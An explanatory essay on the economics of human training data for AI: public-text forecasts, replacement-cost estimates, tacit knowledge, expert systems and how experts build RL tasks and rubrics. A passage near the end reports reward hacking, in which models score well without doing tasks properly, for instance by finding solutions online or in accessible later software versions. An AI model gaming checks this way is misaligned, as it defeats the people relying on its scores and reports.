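# The price of human data and AI progress beyond public text

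## What public text supplied for free, and what lies beyond it

Large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code, acquire most of their abilities by training on enormous collections of human writing. Their developers gathered most of that writing from the public web, where it cost little beyond downloading and filtering. But much of what people know never reached the web. Hospitals keep patient files, companies keep email, and a good tax adviser can sense which deductions an inspector will question. A developer who wants to train a model on such material usually has to pay somebody for it. The price of that knowledge, and whether it could slow AI progress, depends first on how much models can learn from the free text.

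### Tokens and the stages of training

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, a little less than the King James Bible. Readers can use the price per million tokens to compare the cost of text that developers obtained in different ways.

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one, and training then adjusts the model to raise that probability. The pre-training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities assigned to the actual next tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*,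 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that pre-training produces.

Post-training follows pre-training and uses smaller, purpose-made data to shape what the model can do and how it behaves. In some of it, the model learns to imitate sample answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards what scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits the RL stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. RL can improve capability a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,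 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to RL.

The stages of training need very different amounts of human data. In 2024 the largest pre-training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-made material, from which the model generated trillions more. So a developer could pay several hundred thousand times as much per token for that material as for pre-training text and still spend about the same on each.

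### How much public text there is

The best-known estimate of the free supply comes from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projects that developers will be training on datasets as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval).

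Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, though the figure could be as low as 100 billion or as high as 1,200 billion. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. They multiplied these figures, accounting for the uncertainty in each, and got a median of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web. As a check, they also made an estimate from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens, which they treat as a ceiling because it includes pages that search engines cannot reach.

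| Body of text | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including unindexed pages | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Effective stock, after the corrections below | 300 | 100–1,000 |

The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens comes from two adjustments to the raw count. The first removes junk: from published filtering experiments, they judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. The second multiplies the stock by three to five, because a model can benefit from reading the same text several times. Without that multiplier, about 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens are worth training on.

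To project demand, they extrapolated the growth in dataset size across about 80 language models published since 2010, which was 2.4-fold a year. They gave equal weight to a second projection based on computing power. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), and a fixed amount of computing produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the number of operations and D the number of tokens, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so D = √(20C/6). A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 400 trillion tokens. In their median projection, developers reach that scale and use up the stock of public text in 2028.

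The date comes sooner if developers "overtrain", meaning they exceed the 20-to-1 ratio. Many do, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. At five times the usual ratio, the stock lasts only until 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out by 2025. Progress would not stop as soon as the stock was fully used. Developers could keep enlarging their models while holding the text fixed, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they could increase computing power up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off.

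### How the forecast has held up

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the forecast, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. Two findings overturned that prediction within two years. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Models could also usefully train on the same text more than once, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. The predicted date moved because researchers changed their minds about which text was usable, and they could do so again.

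Nobody outside the companies can directly check the 2024 version of the forecast. OpenAI and Google had not disclosed the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred them from estimates of computing power. The same method gives a rough answer for 2026. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the forecast expects the stock of text to run out. Most of Anthropic's frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ operations, including RL, according to company figures relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a reply to that post notes that the biggest ones may have taken more.

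By the formula above, 10²⁶ operations correspond to 18 trillion tokens at the standard ratio. But *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that developers overtrain frontier models by up to a hundred times. The text needed grows with the square root of that factor, so at a hundred times the same run would need 180 trillion tokens, and a run of Grok 4's size would need more than 300 trillion. Developers may therefore have used anywhere from a small part of the public stock to nearly all of it.

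The evidence on whether a shortage of text has held anyone back is better, and so far it suggests that it hasn't. Pre-training runs did stop growing for a while, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that since early 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times faster than between 2022 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a text shortage blocking progress. But the measurement is narrow, because OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own computer code, and code is one of the few fields where synthetic data (training data that models produce) had already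 proved reliable by 2024. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the sample was small, and that the same figures show very little pre-training progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

Some researchers still write as if the limit on public text were close. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) says data has replaced computing power as the main bottleneck, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) speaks of a "hard limit". Both cite the Villalobos forecasts for this, so they provide little independent support. The second also cites earlier experiments in which repeating the same text brought almost no benefit after about four passes, which leaves little room to extend the supply by reusing it.

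Epoch AI's update, *AI in 2030*, still says that public human text may well run out before 2030, but that data as a whole should not, because developers can turn to images, video and synthetic data. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) likewise think developers may get past a shortage "relatively smoothly" by training on data that models generate as they act.

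Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of each year's model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, while better designs had cut it 3.7-fold. The experiment used very little computing power, and data quality may matter less in large models. But if most past gains did come from collecting and cleaning free text, developers will need another source of improvement once there is none left to collect or clean.

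### Knowledge outside the stock

A hospital has several possible sources of data beyond public text. Its files hold years of notes on patients. Its specialists could write down how they would treat a difficult case, if someone asked and paid them. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say which signs they noticed.

The patient notes are private records that already exist, as are emails, internal company documents and chat messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) and messaging apps hold as many again. At the rate datasets were growing, all of it would extend the supply by only a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use most of it, because training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected such a use, the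 writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies hold separate pieces. Copying a record costs next to nothing, so a buyer pays mainly for permission and cleaning.

Specialists can write down expert knowledge on request, with the buyer paying for hours of skilled work. Epoch AI expects such material to become more valuable, especially hard problems whose solutions are easy to check and knowledge in fields with little public text, such as programming languages with little published code. It concedes that there is little empirical evidence on this.

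The nurse's sense of trouble is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state. Asking the nurse for an essay will not produce it, so somebody has to design a way to draw it out, perhaps by having the nurse judge a series of cases. The buyer pays for that design work on top of the nurse's time.

### Three ways to price data

Replacement cost is what it would cost to produce an equally useful dataset from scratch. It works well for material that people can write to order, where it depends mostly on wages and hours worked, but poorly for old records, since no amount of money will produce a second set of genuine patient histories from the past decade.

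Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they own, in this case private data. Researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. It reflects objections that a wage calculation leaves out, such as a patient's reluctance to let strangers read a diagnosis.

An observed market price is what a buyer paid. It is the most reliable of these numbers, but it covers only completed deals whose terms became known.

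In a voluntary sale, the price cannot fall below the seller's WTA. It also cannot exceed the data's value to the buyer or its replacement cost, above which the buyer would commission a substitute. If the WTA is higher than either of those limits, no sale happens and no price is recorded, so market prices alone make data look cheaper than it is. These limits don't apply to web scraping, because developers paid nothing and never learned what the writers would have accepted.

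### What it would mean for price to limit progress

Running out of data means that no more exists, so no budget can buy it. The 2024 forecast concerns this kind of limit, but only for public text. Other data can be bought, and its price could hold back progress in two ways.

The data that some capability requires might cost more than any developer can spend, depending on how much is needed. A price per token that rules out a new pre-training corpus may be trivial for post-training. Three hundred trillion tokens would cost $300 million at one dollar per million tokens and $300 billion at a thousand dollars per million. The higher figure is roughly the scale of spending that Villalobos and colleagues consider when they imagine paying people to write text on a web-like scale. At the same thousand dollars per million, thirty million tokens of expert problems would cost $30,000.

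The price of data can also limit progress when a developer has plenty of money. Once another dollar of data adds less capability than a dollar spent on chips or researchers' salaries, a sensible developer stops buying data, even if more is for sale. Models keep improving, but more slowly than they would if data were free. This limit can take effect long before a developer runs out of money, and it shifts whenever chips get cheaper or training methods make better use of each example.

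The cases are hard to tell apart from outside. Villalobos and colleagues observed in 2024 that the leading labs spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck. A reversal would suggest that labs badly needed data and could still afford it. Continued low spending is ambiguous, because a lab buys little data both when free text is enough and when paid data isn't worth the price.

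## The cost of paying people to write a training corpus

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They argue that developers should compensate the people whose writing they used, but they chose assumptions that keep the estimate low. Even so, they estimated that for most models the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training.

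### The calculation

Kandpal and Raffel estimate the cost from the number of words in a model's training dataset. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. The estimate includes no paid time to think, look things up or revise, and it doesn't account for quality. At these rates, someone would finish a 90,000-word novel in 50 hours and earn $192.50 for it.

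A person writing 30 words a minute produces 1,800 words an hour. At $3.85 an hour, the text costs about $2,140 per million words, or roughly $1,600 per million tokens at three-quarters of a word per token.

Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4's dataset at 4.9 trillion words, which would cost $10.5 billion at this rate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million. The text would therefore have cost about 260 times as much as the training, close to the 300 times that Kandpal and Raffel report.

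They estimate that paying people to write the training data for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, would cost about 6,000 times as much as training the model. That is far above the headline range, mostly because DeepSeek trained the model so cheaply. Epoch AI's table lists its dataset as about three times the size of GPT-4's, but its training compute as only about a fifth. The ratio rises whenever a developer finds a cheaper way to train, even if the price of writing stays the same, so it's a poor guide to whether text is expensive, and the price per million tokens is more useful.

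### Words or tokens?

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* measures datasets in words but doesn't state how it converts tokens to words. The conversion matters because Epoch AI's table, which lists the kind of figures the estimate needs, mixes the two units. Its number for GPT-4 comes from unconfirmed reports that the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.75 to get words, then halved it on the assumption that the model was trained on all the text twice. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains that Epoch AI counts each piece of text once, however often it is used in training, which is the right count for this estimate because a writer only has to write a passage once.

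For DeepSeek-V3, however, the table lists 14.8 trillion tokens without converting them to words. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, the guide to Epoch AI's counting rules, recommends 0.75 words per token for English and one for Chinese, but calls these values "mainly guesstimates".

If Kandpal and Raffel treated the 14.8 trillion tokens as words, they overstated the cost of an English dataset by a third, and the ratio of data cost to training cost should be about 4,500. Their published ratio implies that training cost $5.3 million if they didn't convert tokens to words and $4.0 million if they did. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours, so these come to $1.90 and $1.42 per chip-hour. Either rate could be right, so the published ratio doesn't show whether they made the conversion.

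An error of a third is small compared with the uncertainty in the datasets. Epoch AI classes its GPT-4 entry as "speculative". *Estimation* defines this as meaning that the least certain figure in the entry could be up to 31 times too high or too low, at 90% confidence.

### The bill for 15 trillion tokens

Several models from 2024, including DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At $1,600 per million tokens, that much new text would cost $24 billion. Writing it would take 6.25 billion hours, or a year of full-time work from about 3.1 million people. Replacing all 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable public text would cost $96 billion to $160 billion.

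These totals cover only the cost of typing. A professional who earns $100 an hour and writes 500 words in that time would need 2,000 hours to write a million words, at a cost of $200,000. At that rate, a million tokens (750,000 words) would cost $150,000, and 15 trillion tokens would cost $2.25 trillion, about 94 times the first estimate. Higher pay accounts for a factor of 26, and slower writing for another factor of 3.6.

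Kandpal and Raffel checked their method against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and found that the actual cost was about 400 times their estimate. The Chicago broadcaster WTTW reports that the edition first published in 1974 cost more than $32 million before printing. If they used that figure, their estimate must have been about $80,000, enough to pay for 37 million words at their rate. That is a plausible length for a thirty-volume encyclopaedia, which suggests that they compared a cost in 1974 dollars with an estimate based on a recent wage. American consumer prices have risen roughly sixfold since then, so in today's money the actual cost would be more than 2,000 times their estimate.

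| Basis of the estimate | Cost per million tokens | Cost of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $3.85 an hour, 1,800 words an hour | $1,600 | $24 billion |
| $100 an hour, 500 words an hour | $150,000 | $2.25 trillion |
| 400 times the first row, as for *Britannica* | $640,000 | $9.6 trillion |

*Britannica* needed scholars to write the articles and editors to plan and correct them, whereas most web pages had neither. The check therefore shows that the method badly underestimates the cost of careful reference writing. It is weak evidence that the method also underestimates the cost of a forum post, which somebody may have typed at 30 words a minute without much thought.

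A training corpus contains both kinds of writing, and the expensive kind accounts for most of the cost even when there is little of it. If professionals wrote one-twentieth of the 15 trillion tokens and typists paid $3.85 an hour wrote the rest, the total would be about $135 billion, with more than four-fifths going to the professionals. One-twentieth may be too low, since source code made up 15% of the training data for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B, for example, and programmers don't produce working code at 1,800 words an hour. So $24 billion is best read as a minimum for commissioning a corpus of that size at the wages assumed, and the actual cost could easily be several times higher.

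### Compared with what?

The claim that text would cost hundreds of times as much as training also depends on which training costs are counted. The $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate for GPT-4 covers electricity and the value the chips lost during the final training run. Buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million, but the chips kept most of that value for later use. The text, at $10.5 billion, would cost only about 13 times as much as the hardware.

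The $40 million also leaves out staff and the experiments that came before the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. For the four models they studied in detail, including GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, counting company shares as pay. Adding both would put GPT-4 at very roughly $70 million to $310 million, and the text would cost 30 to 150 times as much. Text remains the largest expense on any of these measures, but by a much smaller multiple.

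Training has also become more expensive. By July 2026, the most expensive run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to a chart of Epoch AI's estimates kept by the author Dror Poleg. Having 15 trillion tokens written at the lowest wage would cost 60 times as much as a $400 million run. The labs don't say how much text their newest models use, but if it's ten times as much, the ratio would again be 600.

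### Could the developers have paid?

Kandpal and Raffel then compared the cost of the datasets with the revenue of ten companies that train models. The data would have cost more than 10% of revenue at eight of the companies, and more than the entire revenue at three. Kandpal and Raffel describe this cost as a significant financial liability.

The five companies between those two marks could spread the cost over several years, because a developer would buy a corpus once and could train several generations of models on it. If the corpus stayed useful for five years, a cost equal to 10% of a company's annual revenue would come to 2% a year. At professional rates, the same company would have to pay more than nine times its annual revenue, and no plausible period of reuse would make that affordable.

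The industry as a whole now spends enough on data to make the $24 billion look possible. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay by willdepue, puts payments to outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, so the cheapest version of the corpus would cost about three and a half years of that spending. The essay gives no source for its figure, and it argues for spending far more on data. According to the essay, labs license private datasets and pay experts to make difficult training tasks. Hiring people to write general text instead seems a poor use of the money when so much text is free.

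### What replacement cost leaves out

Kandpal and Raffel estimate the cost of commissioning a corpus of a given size. Their larger claim is that paying the writers should be the biggest expense in making a model. That claim needs further argument, because the cost of having a text written again doesn't determine what anyone should pay for the existing copy.

A buyer cares about what the text adds to a model. Leaving out any single blog would almost certainly not make the model worse, because millions of other pages cover the same ground. The developer therefore has no reason to pay the blog's author for the hours spent on it, and could make the same argument to every other author. But a developer who left out all of their work would have no model. This lends some support to Kandpal and Raffel's position, because the whole collection can be worth a great deal even though each piece is worth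 almost nothing to the buyer. Negotiating with each author separately would never reveal that. How to divide the collection's value is a question of fairness or bargaining power, which can't be settled by calculating wages.

The price that owners would accept for their text is just as uncertain, and the hours spent writing it are a weak guide. Most people who wrote on the web did so for their own reasons and still have what they wrote, so many might accept much less than a wage for letting a developer copy it. A publisher might also accept less for a finished book, because it has already paid for the writing. Other owners might refuse several times the wage, for example if the text is private or if they expect to lose work to the model.

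A dataset's size is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Kandpal and Raffel price a dataset with as many words as the original, but a smaller one might be just as useful, so their estimate could be too high. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites efficiency gains of six to nine times from selecting, filtering and synthesising data. If those gains carried over fully to the amount of text needed, about 2 trillion tokens could replace 15 trillion, and the lowest estimate would fall from $24 billion to around $3 billion. But Kandpal and Raffel's estimate could also be too low, since three million people typing without pause or research would probably produce a dull, repetitive corpus that is worse than the original.

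The amount of new text a developer needs probably matters most. Developers already have the public web, so they need to buy only what it lacks, and for post-training that may be very little. Thirty million tokens, roughly the scale of the human-made material behind DeepSeek's R1, would cost $4.5 million from the professionals at $100 an hour, a trivial sum for a frontier lab (a company training models at or near the highest capability of the day). Small expert datasets can cost more per token than this, because the hard part is often finding a problem that teaches the model something new. The wage calculation also assumes that professionals can write down whatever the model needs to learn, but much of what they know has never been put into words.

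## How experts' unwritten knowledge is turned into training data

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the best-known account of why people often can't explain what they know how to do. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). For example, a cyclist balances by coordinating many small muscular acts, but can ride well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of what those acts are.

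Polanyi's explanation is that people attend to one thing by relying on others. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and misses the stroke if they look at the bat instead. Recognition works the same way, so a witness who can't describe a suspect's face may still pick the suspect out of a line-up. British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the picture was only one clue among several. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but learn to diagnose at the bedside, under a teacher.

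Polanyi accepted that the hidden details of a skill can sometimes be identified. In experiments he cites, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when asked. They could notice the right ones once someone had pointed them out. But a learner who has a list of the details still has to discover how to combine them, which no teacher can fully explain. So an expert's account of their own skill may be incomplete or false, even when their judgement of a particular case is excellent.

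### Experts as rule-writers

From the 1960s to the 1980s, AI researchers tried to capture expertise by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. They called the resulting programs expert systems. One of them, SACON, advised engineers on structural analysis. One of its rules was, roughly, to expect fatigue if the part is metal, the engineer can tolerate an error of 5% to 30%, the stress is above a certain level, and the load will repeat between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

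Experts' rules were slow to collect. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) write in *Knowledge Engineering* that putting specialist knowledge into a program was already an obvious bottleneck in their early work on DENDRAL, a chemistry program. For MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, an expert proposed a rule, and a "knowledge engineer" coded it and reran old cases. They discussed any problems, then the expert tried new cases until another fault appeared and the process started again.

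Some experts needed to see similar rules before they could say how certain a new one was, and sometimes they had to understand how the program would use it, although the builders had hoped that experts could add each rule without looking at the rest. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, adds that contradictions between experts were often too subtle for a program or an engineer to catch, so a single expert had to oversee the whole collection. A leading physician and several colleagues worked for more than ten years on INTERNIST, a diagnostic program, and it covered about 30% of internal medicine.

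The work of encoding expert knowledge continued after a system went into use. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway and colleagues (1987) report that about half the rules in XCON, which configured computer systems, changed every year. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, had an easier time with CLOT, a prototype for diagnosing bleeding disorders that they built in three days. But its knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no experienced physician had refined it.

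The largest attempt began in 1984, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense. Lenat (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat", which textbooks leave out because every reader knows them. In 1986, Lenat expected the project to need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years. According to Liu's *Cyc*, it ended up with 30 million rules after 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

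| System | Rules | Reported effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 450 | Two years | Buchanan |
| SACON | 170 | About four hours per rule | Bennett and Engelmore |
| CLOT | 60 | About one hour per rule | Bennett and Engelmore |
| XCON | 6,200 | Seven years | Soloway and colleagues |
| Cyc | 30 million | 2,000 person-years | Liu |

On average, each rule in Cyc cost about $6.70 and took about eight minutes. If a typical rule holds as much information as ten words of English, the whole collection is equivalent to about 400 million tokens and cost $500,000 per million tokens. That is more than three times the estimated price of ordinary professional writing at $100 an hour. The collection is also far smaller than any modern pre-training dataset.

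Liu concludes that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, defend the approach because a person can trace every step of the system's reasoning back to its source. Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes how Cyc saw from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc's builders spent four decades on knowledge of this kind, which is easy to state, but much of what a specialist knows is harder to put into words.

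### What experts supply now

Developers now spend far more on expert knowledge than Cyc's backers did. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At that rate, it spends Cyc's entire budget, unadjusted for inflation, every 50 days. For 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix, a reporter interviewed more than 30 people who do such work, and few of their assignments resemble writing rules.

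Some experts write ideal worked solutions, which the developer trains the model to imitate. They may also write a "reasoning trace", which explains each step in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Imitation needs only one good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs many attempts of varying quality. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for Epoch AI, report that imitation is therefore more practical when good answers are easy to produce but hard to score. A finished answer leaves out the false starts and the options that the expert dismissed without noticing. A reasoning trace should fill some of those gaps, but it relies on experts explaining their own thinking, which Polanyi gave reasons to distrust.

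Comparing answers takes much less work for the expert, who reads two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model that scores any answer. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the usual method assumes that an expert will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)), and it adjusts the scores until they fit the experts' choices. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A leads by one point. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. The choices don't record the experts' reasons, so the scoring model may learn to reward length or a confident tone. Phoenix reports that chatbots trained on human ratings became good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough to be very useful.

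Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code works. To get similar feedback in other professions, AI companies have paid for rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers to tasks that have no single right solution. A lawyer might give five points for identifying the governing clause, three for noting a deadline and two for recommending a next step. A second model checks each of the trained model's attempts against the list, and an attempt that meets only the first two criteria scores eight out of ten. A rubric records more of the lawyer's reasons than a comparison does, but it leaves out anything the lawyer didn't think to list.

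Other tasks can be scored fully automatically. The expert helps build an RL environment, a simulated setting such as a copy of an office program, and supplies a task with an answer that a computer can check. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model makes a table of revenue by region in a replica of Excel, and a program compares it with a reference solution. Such scoring is easy to repeat and hard to dispute, but it covers only what the program can measure. One researcher told them that many pieces of code will pass the same tests even though some are better designed than others.

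Developers can also record people at work. A screen recording shows what a worker saw and what they clicked or typed next, and a model can learn to predict the next action. The recording doesn't show what the worker was thinking during a pause, or why they ignored a message. A camera can record physical skills in the same way, but it doesn't capture what the hands feel. Polanyi describes how a person exploring a cavity with a probe feels its tip touch the wall, though the only pressure is on their fingers. In an experiment he cites, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The researchers could detect the twitch only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times, so a camera would have missed it. But workers don't have to explain anything when they are recorded, so recording may be the best of these methods for skills that people can perform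 but not describe.

### One task, from draft to training

Phoenix describes teams of professionals who role-play the staff of an invented company, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres, and produce a hundred or more files, including minutes, presentations and financial forecasts. A management consultant might then write a task that asks the model to read the files and advise the board.

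The first draft of the task is probably too easy. Labs sometimes want only tasks that current models fail, so the consultant changes the request until the model makes a mistake. For example, the model might use an early forecast of electricity prices that a later email corrected. The consultant then writes the ideal answer and a rubric, which gives points for using the corrected forecast, for including the cost of a grid connection, and for saying what would change the recommendation.

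The model then attempts the task 64 or 128 times in trial runs. A common form of RL compares each attempt's score with the group average. If a pass counts as one point and two of 64 attempts pass, the average is about 0.03. The two successes score 0.97 above it, so training strongly reinforces what the model did in them. If every attempt fails or every attempt passes, all the scores equal the average and the model has nothing to learn from. People whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success per batch. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128.

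If the model fails every attempt in a batch, the task may be hard or impossible. To find out which, a second consultant tries the task without seeing the first one's answer. If they succeed, the task is feasible, and the lab might keep it for later in training, when the model has improved. If they fail, the files may lack a necessary figure, or the rubric may require a conclusion that only its author would reach.

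Reviewers also read the attempts that scored well to check that the model didn't find a way round the problem. An answer might earn the point for the grid connection by mentioning it in a list of possible costs, without including it in the total. The consultant then has to tighten the criterion, and the trial runs start again. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a scorer robust. Once the model passes the task about 70% of the time, the lab may discard the task and move on to harder ones.

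### Why recognition can be enough

Expert systems such as MYCIN could only apply rules that experts had managed to state. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts and the expert only has to judge which are better, even if they can't explain why. Training then strengthens whatever led to the better attempts, including patterns that neither the expert nor the developer could describe.

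Rubrics bring back some of the old difficulty because the expert has to put criteria into words, but each criterion has to hold for only one task. The consultant only needs to know that the board should use the corrected forecast here, without having a general theory of which forecasts to trust, and nobody has to reconcile that judgement with thousands of others. The model has to learn the general pattern from many tasks, as Polanyi's pupil has to work out what the teacher couldn't say.

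Experts can train a model by recognizing good work instead of stating a rule, but only if the model sometimes produces good work, because they can't reward an answer that never appears. Imitating a few worked solutions can raise the success rate from zero to the few per cent at which RL begins to work. However, the trained model can't reliably state the rule any more than the experts could, so it lacks the traceable reasoning that Lenat and Marcus value in Cyc.

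### Where the methods fail

These methods tend to hide disagreement among experts. Suppose that 60% of doctors prefer a cautious answer and 40% prefer a direct one. Under the formula for comparisons, the cautious answer scores 0.4 points higher. A model trained only to maximise its score will then always give the cautious answer, even though 40% of doctors prefer the direct one. With a rubric, the outcome depends on who wrote it. MYCIN's builders had to deal with such conflicts because contradictory rules could break the program, but training a model on contradictory scores produces no error message.

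Omissions from a rubric are hard to fix because an experienced reader may sense that a report is wrong before they can say why, and will list only the reasons that come to mind. A second expert can add more, but both may rely on a cue that neither has noticed. It would make sense to have experts compare some of the highest-scoring answers without the rubric, since a disagreement between their choices and the scores would show that the rubric had missed something.

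RL makes these omissions worse, because the model searches for whatever earns points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of a task's quality, even though models' behavior had improved over the previous year. In coding tasks, models have looked up the solution online or found it in later versions of the software that the task's author had left accessible. Training on a task with a loophole teaches the model to look for more loopholes.

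Experts can also evade the controls on their work. A retail specialist told Phoenix that the time allowed for each task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The specialist began switching off the monitoring software and asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write questions they could not answer correctly. Data companies forbid this because they are selling human judgement. Shorter deadlines may therefore reduce the cost of a task but also remove the human judgement that customers are paying for.

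Nobody has published how much human work the training tasks cover, but public benchmarks give a rough idea of where task-writers have focused. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to an official list of American occupations and found that only 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%, had at least five test questions. Mercor sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and it warns that its incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is. The private collections that labs train on may also be much broader.

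To cover more of that work, developers would need many more tasks of the same quality. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was fairly easy, but the hard part was managing them and checking what they produced. One founder said the company could earn more if it could make good tasks faster.

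## What an expert-made training task costs

The buyer of a training task pays for the expert's time writing it, the reviewers' time checking it, and the tasks that reviewers rejected. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder of an RL environment company had mostly seen prices in that range and said that $20,000 "would be rare but possible". Prices that high come up for especially complex software tasks.

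### The formula

A simple formula explains most of that range:

Price = (H × w) ÷ a + E ÷ n + M

H is the number of hours that authors and reviewers spend on each attempted task, and w is their hourly wage. a is the share of attempted tasks that pass review. Dividing by a spreads the cost of rejected tasks over the accepted ones, so if half fail, the cost of each accepted task includes two attempts. E is the price of the environment, and n is the number of tasks that share it. M is the vendor's margin, which covers its own staff, software and profit.

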